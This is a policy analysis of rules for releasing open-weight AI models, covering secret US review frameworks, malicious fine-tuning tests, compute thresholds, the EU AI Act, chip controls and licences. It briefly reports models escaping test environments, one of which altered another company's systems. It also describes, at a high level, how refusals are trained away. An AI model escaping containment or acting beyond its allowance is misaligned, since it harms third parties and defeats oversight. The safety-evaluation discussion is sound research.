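The order does not exclude open models. Their exemption reportedly appears in the detailed framework, which officials finished by August 1 but did not publish. Ramkumar (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the framework covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability. Three unnamed people told Politico that it exempts open-weight models, and they did not limit this to American ones, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost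 ‘open’ models*. More than 25 organisations asked the White House to publish the text. Officials had previewed it to selected companies but mostly not to smaller and open-source developers, writes Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. The framework was still secret on September 10, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

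The exemption for open models can reasonably be defended because they trail closed ones by months, so officials will normally see a new ability in a closed model first. That is enough if the review is meant to give early warning, but criminals may benefit most when the same ability arrives without safeguards. A "state of the art" threshold also rises over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well in AISI's tests as Mythos 5, which the Commerce Department had restricted in June. But by November Mythos 5 was no longer state of the art, so an open model like Kimi might escape review even without the exemption.

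Mark MacCarthy objects in Tech Policy Press that publishing a model's weights is a separate business decision and doesn't make the model any safer. His example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that reached the internet during a hacking test and altered another company's internal systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. He argues that it makes no sense to excuse the new version from testing for that reason. According to security researchers he cites, Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 also escaped its test environment, though it didn't break into anyone else's systems.

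He is right about accidents of this kind, which can happen to any honest user. The case against the exemption is even stronger for deliberate misuse, because a developer can fix a closed model after release.

### Who should test, and what should block a release

Developers have the best tools for testing their own models, but also the strongest reason to want them to pass. Outside firms are more independent, but they may depend on developers for business, and they make mistakes too. Muse Spark got out because Irregular, the firm testing it, had misconfigured the test. Governments know more about real attacks, but the NSA also breaks into foreign computers, so it has its own uses for a model that hacks well. Outsiders also can't check a classified threshold.

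Proposals in Congress are divided over who should test AI models. Senator Maria Cantwell, a leading Democrat, wants the federal government to have a role, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). OpenAI has endorsed a plan for third-party safety reviews, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. It would be sensible for developers to do the expensive preparation and for a government institute to supply test tasks the developers have never seen.

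Deciding what counts as failure is harder. Stan (2026) reported in September, in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, that Senate negotiators wanted a power to block unsafe models, but testers need a definition of "unsafe" that they can apply. A model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they already have, in making known biological threats. That is the right criterion, but testing it directly takes a laboratory trial like the one by Hong and colleagues, which is slow and expensive. Developers therefore use substitutes, such as questions about mistakes in laboratory procedures.

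A low score on these substitutes is more informative than a high one. OpenAI's researchers note that a model that does badly on hacking tests probably lacks skills it would need for a real attack, but a good score doesn't prove that it could carry one out. In August 2025, every model they tested scored zero on their simulated networks without hints. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. Testers can no longer rule out danger from the best open models just by showing that they fail, so officials will have to decide how much ability is too much.

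### Testing the version an attacker would build

An open model needs a further kind of test, because the version that does harm may not be the one its developer published. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) accepts that a rigorous assessment should cover the ways a malicious person could feasibly modify the model. OpenAI's researchers called their method malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good training software and at least a million dollars for computing, but who couldn't build such a model from scratch.

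The researchers first used further reinforcement learning to reward gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, until it refused almost none. The model kept its general ability. They then trained separate versions for biology and hacking. The biology version practised on specialist questions, using a web browser, and on laboratory procedures into which another model had inserted errors. The hacking version practised on 264 puzzles from security competitions, with websites containing the solutions blocked.

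The biology training raised scores substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing. The biology-trained version beat OpenAI's closed o3 by one point on one of the company's own biology tests and did worse on the others. It roughly matched o3 on average on tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, but fell short of human experts at finding errors in procedures. The hacking training hardly helped, because the model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that neither version reached "High", and the company released the original model.

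This test was much more demanding than checking whether the published model refuses, but it can still miss abilities. The researchers note that they used small training sets and simple tools, and that they didn't restore the biology documents they had filtered out of the original training data. They also didn't fine-tune the rival open models, but that error makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison.

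TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 is GLM-5.2's base model with more training. Its ExploitBench score was more than twice as high as GLM-5.2's, so OpenAI's finding that extra hacking training added little doesn't carry over to stronger models. To judge the risk of releasing GLM-5.2, a tester in June would have had to predict how much more training could improve it. Few criminals could match Z.ai's training, but some governments could, as could another company that meant no harm.

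The method also requires an outside tester to have the unpublished weights, good security to protect them, and enough chips and skilled staff to train a large model. A small open developer probably couldn't pay for this, so a rule requiring it would need either public funding or a cheap preliminary test that exempts weak models.

### Why training compute is a poor substitute

Counting training operations takes far less work than testing a model. A developer can estimate the number before training starts, and nobody has to agree on what counts as a dangerous ability. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argued for regulatory thresholds based on this number, but recommended that regulators update them and combine them with other measures.

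The threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which appears in both the abandoned American rule and China's draft, shows what goes wrong without those additions. By Kaplan's figures it misses most of the 2026 Claude models, and it probably misses Kimi K3 too, though it may catch Fable 5. By the formula applied earlier to Kimi K2, a model using 100 billion weights for each word fragment would reach the threshold only after about 167 trillion fragments:

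10²⁶ ÷ (6 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.67 × 10¹⁴

That is almost 11 times as much text as Moonshot reported using for Kimi K2.

Better methods lower the compute needed for a given ability every year. If the requirement falls to a third each year, an ability that took 10²⁶ operations at the start of 2025 takes about 1.1 × 10²⁵ two years later. Distillation lowers it further for developers that train on another model's outputs. Two models built on the same base, like GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, can also have similar total training compute but very different hacking ability.

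Lowering the threshold creates the opposite problem of covering too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. Many of those will be far from the frontier by then. Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. But raising it would let through dangerous models that need less compute. Compute is acceptable as one reason to test a model, alongside a quick check of its abilities, but it is a poor reason to forbid its release.

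### Z.ai's two-week delay

In mid-August 2026 Z.ai tried a staged release. It announced GLM-5.3 but said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Z.ai let selected security partners use the model in controlled environments before it published the weights. It also offered to scan the code of open-source projects for bugs, and said that its GLM models had already found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious. Some were in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers.

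OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of hacking, and keep that requirement in place. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with Z.ai's temporary guardrails. Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people changed or used the model after release.

The delay did little to strengthen the safeguards, since Anthropic estimated that removing the model's refusals cost only about $1,200. That autumn, the attacker who broke into South Korean banks used GLM-5.3 for part of the attack.

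The delay probably did more for software repair. Partners had two weeks to use the model to look for flaws before criminals could download it, and each flaw they fixed stayed fixed. But two weeks is a short time to write, test and install a repair. In the earlier example, a delay of that length prevented about a tenth of the remaining harm. The scans for open-source projects could continue after release, so not all of their benefit came from the delay.

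Z.ai also named the release date at launch, before it had finished the evaluation. It could presumably have changed its mind, but this looks more like a waiting period than a test the model could fail. Still, Z.ai had strong commercial reasons to publish at once, and it accepted a delay that gave defenders a head start while the American framework did not cover open models. A regulator could ask for a longer delay and agree beforehand on which results would extend it.

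A regulator would also need to know that a model exists. A model called Ox Alpha became popular on OpenRouter and other services before Z.ai confirmed that it was GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version with 320 billion weights. Z.ai published those weights as well.

### Open models under the EU AI Act

The European Union has gone furthest in making evaluation a legal duty, and its AI Act applies that duty to the most powerful open models too. Developers of open-source models can skip some of the Act's documentation requirements unless the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, including by simulating attacks, and must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

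A developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is harmless despite the compute used to train it, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold. The Commission's power matters for DeepSeek's V3, which used about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, only a third of the threshold.

The duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but for an open-weight model this would remove only the official download.

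A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Özcan and colleagues write that because developers can't easily monitor open models once they are released, the code emphasizes safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on the model. Neither the code nor the Act sets a single test score above which a developer may not publish. The developer makes the first judgement about whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so a cautious company and a reckless one could test equally capable models and decide differently.

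### When a failed test amounts to a ban

A developer can still sell a closed model that fails a test after adding filters or limiting access to approved customers. Developers of open models have fewer options, because users can easily remove any safeguard outside the weights. They must either remove the dangerous ability from the model itself, which no one yet knows how to do reliably for hacking, or keep the weights private. They can therefore fairly complain that a rule with the same pass mark for everyone would mainly restrict them.

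MacCarthy accepts that a failed test must lead to a ban, and points out that governments outlaw guns and pirated films even though some people still get them. The comparison fits ordinary users better than determined attackers, who need only one copy. A ban before publication is much more effective than one afterwards, because there may be no copy to find, but in the United States it would have to survive a free-speech challenge.

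A block on releasing a model's weights needn't be permanent. The developer could offer the model through its own service while defenders fix the vulnerabilities it finds, then release the weights once they add little to what people can already download. This might take months for hacking but years for biology, and the developer would have little to gain from a release that late.

### Models published abroad

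A pass mark enforced only in America would apply only to the weaker models. If officials had blocked Amazon's Ergo as too dangerous, anyone could still have downloaded the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro.

American officials can still test foreign models, sometimes early enough to be useful. AISI and CAISI examined Kimi K3 shortly before Moonshot was due to publish its weights. They couldn't have stopped the release, but such a test can help defenders prepare, and a bad result could justify asking American hosts not to offer the model. MacCarthy would make passing the American tests a condition of access to the American market, which he thinks would also give Washington leverage in talks with China. That leverage would be limited, because companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese weights without paying the developers. A condition on sales would affect Chinese companies' hosted services more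 than their free downloads, and Alibaba runs its own model repository outside American control.

China's participation would therefore add a great deal, and it wouldn't need new procedures. MOFCOM's draft already requires developers to file a declaration before publishing restricted weights, and officials could make the automatic licence depend on a test result. The two governments agreed in September to begin talks on AI. Hacking would be an awkward place to start, because each side wants those abilities for itself and wouldn't readily show the other its tests. A shared test of whether models can help with biological weapons is more plausible, and Amodei also sees room for cooperation there.

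## What restrictions do to open-model development

Chip rules, bans and release tests affect how large a model developers train, whether they publish it and on what terms. Some of these effects were visible by December 2026, but many of the most quoted ones are still forecasts, often from unnamed people who know the companies.

### Late models and smaller upgrades

The clearest delay so far is at Z.ai. The company planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion weights, in November 2026 and missed the date, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One unnamed source attributed the delay partly to better American defences against distillation, and warned that the new rule on rented chips could push the launch into 2027. The explanation for the delay depends on that one person's account, and AI models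 are often late for ordinary reasons.

People familiar with Moonshot told The Business Times that the company expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing. It may not lose all of it, because data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until February 2027 to get a licence, and smaller ones don't need one.

Suppose Moonshot did slow from a release every six months to one a year, but each new model still arrived two months behind the best closed one, roughly as Kimi K3.1 Pro did. On the six-month schedule, Moonshot's lag would grow from two months to eight between releases, averaging five. On the yearly schedule, it would grow from two months to 14, averaging eight, which is three months more. The average lag of the best open model would increase by less than that if other developers released models in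 between, though many of them rent chips in the same places.

In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) forecasts a lag of up to nine months for Chinese models generally. The best of them was about three months behind in early December.

Developers short of chips can also keep improving a model they already have. Four days after the chip rule took effect, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion weights. Z.ai says a new design lets the model match others three or four times as large. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro only 100 days after K3. Further training alone had greatly improved Z.ai's hacking results that summer, so a chip shortage that delays the next large base model may hold back general ability more than hacking ability.

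Restrictions also interact. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, people and data from what they get from America through smuggling, distillation, espionage and the use of American models in their work. They think distillation deserves particular attention because it may contribute a lot and is relatively easy to fix. If they are right, we can learn little about chip controls from the delay at Z.ai, since better defences at OpenAI and Anthropic could have caused it without any change in the supply of chips.

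### Whether a shortage of chips encourages open releases

Because people who run open weights supply their own chips, some observers think chip controls push Chinese laboratories towards openness.

Moonshot's behaviour in July 2026 fits this theory. Within days of launching Kimi K3, it stopped taking new subscribers because it was short of compute (*China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race*, 2026). It published the weights on July 27 (Chang, *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*, 2026). But Moonshot had published Kimi K2 a year earlier, so the shortage didn't create its policy of publishing weights. Companies with plenty of chips publish weights too, including Alibaba, which runs a very large cloud business, and Amazon, which runs the largest in the world.

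The hosting arrangements for K3 are better evidence. Storing its 2.8 trillion weights at one byte each would fill the memory of about 20 H200 chips, and answering queries would take more. More than ten outside companies offered the model, and many ran it on their own chips, according to Tencent Tech's *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成*. Moonshot wanted up to 30% of the revenue from the largest hosts. Lü (2026) reported in *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* that Amazon's Bedrock service began offering K3 on September 21 under a revenue-sharing deal.

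Moonshot can now earn money from American chips that it neither owns nor rents. The November rule doesn't seem to cover this, because Amazon supplies the compute to its own customers, not to Moonshot.

A chip shortage probably strengthens a reason these companies already had to publish their models. This complicates the safety case for chip controls, which may delay or weaken Chinese models but also give developers more reason to release them irreversibly. However, a company that has to pay more for scarce training chips might instead keep its best model closed to earn more from it. If Beijing let in the H200s waiting in Hong Kong and Moonshot still published its next flagship, that would suggest the shortage was never the main reason for publishing.

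### Licences that ask large hosts to pay

Chinese developers have started to attach conditions to their most valuable weights. Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026) compares the terms. Under K3's licence, a company that sells access to the model needs a separate agreement if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 months. Internal use is exempt. Because the threshold counts all revenue, a cloud company with $10 billion in revenue needs an agreement before it sells any access to K3, while a start-up that earns $19 million entirely from serving models needs no agreement.

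Alibaba has put similar conditions on its flagship, Qwen3.8-Max, but a smaller Qwen model keeps a fully permissive licence. MiniMax relaxed its terms, from a ban on commercial use of one model to a $20 million threshold for the next. DeepSeek kept the permissive MIT licence for V4-Pro and raised the price of its own service by 350% at peak hours, which is consistent with a shortage of chips.

These terms are mainly about money, and Chinese companies aren't the only ones using them. Amazon's Ergo also has a revenue-sharing licence, along with an acceptable use policy, according to Lambert (2026), who writes about open models, in *Podcast #21*. Lambert says finding out whether revenue sharing works for the laboratories is crucial. By late August, Huxiu had found no significant income from revenue sharing in any company's accounts.

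Under these terms, sanctions on Moonshot would now stop payments from Amazon. If an American developer's licence requires large hosts to negotiate, it is also a little less certain that the weights count as published under export law.

### Legal uncertainty for developers and hosting sites

The June 2026 order against Anthropic hasn't visibly stopped American companies from publishing weights. Lambert lists Reflection AI's Beam in October, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small in November, and Nvidia's Nemotron 4 Super and Amazon's Ergo on December 1. Nobody can count the releases that companies dropped on legal advice, and those would more likely come from small developers than from Amazon.

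Hosting sites have a harder problem, because they carry other people's models. Hugging Face is an American company, but many of its most popular files come from China, and thousands more are versions of Chinese models altered by people elsewhere. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) points out that when Hugging Face investigated its own break-in, it used Nvidia's compressed copy of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. Under a ban on Chinese models, officials or a court would have to decide whether that copy counted as Chinese, and until they did, a cautious site would probably delete it.

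Something similar happened to Tornado Cash, a program that hides the trail of cryptocurrency payments. The Treasury sanctioned it in August 2022, and GitHub, the main site for sharing software, quickly removed the public code and suspended its developers' accounts. About five weeks later the Treasury explained that Americans could still copy, discuss and teach the code, and GitHub restored it in read-only form. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury couldn't sanction the parts of the program that nobody could own or control.

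Users lost access to that code only briefly, but a Chinese laboratory's page on Hugging Face has far more users than the code had. If the page were removed, the files would survive on private computers and on Alibaba's repository in China. People who switched to Alibaba's repository would lose Hugging Face's checks for malicious files, and American officials would find it harder to see which models were spreading.

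### The June shutdown and the usage figures

Competitors used the shutdown of Anthropic's models in their marketing. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown and promised borderless access. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls", and the American defence contractor Palantir recommended open weights to customers who wanted to control their own AI.

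Graylin and Rosenwasser write that none of this was coincidence. That may be true of the advertising, but a model like GLM-5.2 can't be trained on such short notice. They also mention national models in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates that build on Qwen, but both countries had already chosen it in 2025. The shutdown gave buyers a vivid reason to make a choice that many were already making because of price and control.

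Usage figures don't isolate its effect either. The most quoted figure, Chinese models' 61% share on OpenRouter, was a one-week peak and covered only the ten most-used models. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), published by Mozilla, which has long campaigned for open software, has more recent OpenRouter figures and a survey of developers.

| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out | Source |
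|---|---|---|---|
| 61% Chinese | Traffic among OpenRouter's top ten models in its peak week | Other weeks, less popular models, traffic outside OpenRouter | Graylin and Rosenwasser |
| Eight of the top ten open, seven of them Chinese | OpenRouter models by volume of text, August 2026 | Traffic outside OpenRouter, and how much customers paid | Mozilla |
| 79% use open models, 71% closed | Developers surveyed in 2026 | How much they use each | Mozilla |
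| 41% Chinese | A year of downloads from the leading repository | Whether anyone ran the files | House committees |

OpenRouter's customers want to switch easily between models, so they are probably more sensitive to price than a bank with a long contract. Large companies often buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or a cloud service, and OpenRouter's numbers don't include those purchases. Measuring usage by the amount of text also gives a lot of weight to cheap bulk work.

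The survey gives a better idea of ordinary practice. Half of the developers used both open and closed models, 29% used only open ones, and 21% used only closed ones. Open models reached finished products 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, and the developers' most common complaint was the cost of computing. Open models are clearly in wide use, and a ban would affect many businesses, but the figures don't show that most of the world's AI runs on Chinese weights.

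### Who would replace the Chinese models

If Chinese models disappeared from the American market, Ergo would be the strongest open model left. Raschka gives it 323 points on a public index, compared with 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 368 for the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2. Those scores put Ergo about three months behind Kimi and six months behind the closed frontier. American open models have been closer to the frontier than this. By the same method, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024.

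An average hides large differences between tasks. Amazon (2026) published these scores, mostly from its own tests:

| Model | Software engineering (DeepSWE) | Scientific computing (Terminal-Bench Science) | Amazon's private engineering tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | 77.9 | 35.7 | 58.6 |
| Amazon Ergo (US) | 74.2 | 21.3 | 65.4 |
| GLM-5.3 (China) | 69.5 | 5.7 | 44.3 |
| Inkling 2 Small (US) | 67.3 | 2.9 | 51.3 |
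| Mistral Large 4 (France) | 59.1 | 3.1 | 39.4 |
| Muse Spark Open (US) | 56.6 | 1.0 | 28.1 |
| Beam (US) | 42.0 | 1.0 | 26.4 |

Ergo looks like a fair substitute for Kimi for ordinary programming, but it is much weaker on scientific work. Its lead on Amazon's private tasks is harder to interpret. Amazon kept the task data out of Ergo's training, but it also chose the tasks, which come from the kind of work it built Ergo to do.

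Running Ergo may take some effort too. A TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026) says Amazon optimised it for the company's own chips. The most popular tools for running open models support Ergo, but it was unclear at first how easily customers could run it elsewhere.

It is unclear whether Amazon will keep publishing open models. In July it shut its AGI laboratory, and Lambert and his co-host were surprised when a strong open model followed in December. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-term future of open models depends more on economics than on ability. Amazon can sell the chips and cloud services that run Ergo, but a start-up that gives away its weights needs another source of income. Brookings notes that investors have put far less money into such companies than into OpenAI and Anthropic.

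In August, Republican Senator Jim Banks asked the Trump administration to find incentives for American companies to develop open-weight models, according to GigaLaw's *Senator Urges Trump to Encourage 'Open-Weight AI Models'*. He also wanted less dependence on Chinese models and tighter limits on Chinese developers' use of American chips. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that more American open-source AI was key to competing with China, according to Revell (2026) in *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*.

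The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, the most developed of these ideas, passed a House subcommittee on September 1 (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026). It would have the Commerce Department look for barriers to the use of American open models, work with the companies that make them, and publish comparisons of their cost and performance with those of models from adversary countries. *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (Global Times, 2026) called the bill a sign of deep-seated anxiety in Washington. By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that House committees had approved that summer had reached the floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026), and Evans's bill had passed only a subcommittee.

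The measures Evans's office lists are studies and coordination, which might persuade a cautious company to try Ergo but wouldn't fund a successor. The bill would also have officials examine whether foreign models lack safeguards against misuse, including for biological and nuclear weapons. It wouldn't have them examine the same question for American models, which criminals can alter just as easily.

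### What safety researchers would lose

A researcher can test how a closed model behaves by sending it questions. Studying why it behaves that way usually requires the weights, because the researcher has to record the model's internal activity, alter parts of it, or train it further and see what changes.

Some experiments need more than finished weights. Moonshot's weights, for example, can't be used to repeat the filtering experiment in *Deep Ignorance*. Mozilla found that none of 16 notable open releases came with the full data recipe. Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026), a guest lecture to an AI safety class at Harvard, lists some fully open models, such as EleutherAI's Pythia and Ai2's OLMo. These models mostly come from American and European groups, so neither an American ban nor Chinese limits would remove them.

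A ban would therefore mainly hurt research on strong, recent models. Small models are good enough for many questions about fine-tuning, but researchers can't learn how well safeguards hold in a model that is good at hacking by studying one that can't hack. A ban would also stop law-abiding Americans from looking for backdoors in Chinese models that people elsewhere would keep using.

Closed developers could make up for part of this by letting selected researchers work with their unpublished weights. That would suit studies of the most dangerous abilities and keep the weights away from criminals. But the company would decide who gets access and could withdraw it, and other groups couldn't easily repeat the experiments. Private access would also be hard to arrange for the many American research groups with foreign members, because showing unpublished weights to a foreign doctoral student probably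 counts as an export under the law.

### Three restrictions and three users

The effects of restrictions differ greatly between users. Suppose the United States bans all use of Chinese models, including copies people already have. Separately, suppose China stops its developers from publishing their best new weights but lets foreigners use the models online. Neither government has taken these steps.

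| | US use ban | Chinese publication limits | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| American start-up | Must switch to a closed or non-Chinese open model | Keeps its current model, which ages | Must switch, with fewer new open models to choose from later |
| American university safety group | Loses Chinese models unless the law exempts research | Keeps old weights and can only query new models | Has non-Chinese open models and whatever access closed developers allow |
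| Developer in Indonesia | Keeps the weights, may lose American hosts and customers | Keeps old weights, loses the best new ones | Keeps old weights, but can't use them in products for America |

The start-up reads invoices for other companies and uses Kimi K3.1 Pro through an American host. Each month it sends the model three billion tokens and gets 400 million back. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists Moonshot's prices as $2 per million tokens sent and $10 per million returned. If the host charges the same, the monthly bill is $6,000 plus $4,000, or $10,000. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol has the same prices, so switching to it wouldn't raise the bill unless it needed more tokens for the same work. Claude Opus 5.5 costs twice as much.

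A ban might therefore harm the start-up less than people in the debate suggest, at least at first. It would have to test the new model, and it could no longer run its own altered copy unless it chose Ergo or another permitted open model. Prices could also rise later, since OpenAI and Anthropic would no longer have to compete with Kimi in America. Under the Chinese limits, the start-up could carry on as before, but after a year its model would be more than a year behind the frontier.

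A ban's effect on the university group depends on whether it exempts research. An exemption would preserve nearly all of the group's work while barely undermining the ban's purpose, because a laboratory that studies a model isn't building a hospital's software on it. Without an exemption, the group could move to Ergo. At one byte per weight, Ergo's 1.1 trillion weights would just about fit in the memory of one large server with eight H200s, which many universities would have to rent.

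Chinese limits would be worse for the group in the long run because no American exemption could lift them. The group could still query Moonshot's new models over the internet, but it couldn't look inside them or test how easily someone could remove their safeguards. Testing the safeguards this way would matter less if nobody published the weights.

The Indonesian developer would be little affected by an American ban if it sold only in Indonesia. It could download the model files from Alibaba's repository if Hugging Face removed them, and rent computers in Asia to run the models. A developer that also sold to Americans would have more trouble, because it might need one product for them and another for everyone else.

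Chinese limits would make that developer choose between depending on a foreign service and using an open model from America or Europe. After the June 2026 shutdown, it might trust neither government fully, though a downloaded copy of Ergo would protect it from another shutdown. A criminal in Jakarta would have almost the same options, so an American ban would leave the criminal with every Chinese model, while Chinese limits would leave only old Chinese models and whatever developers elsewhere published.
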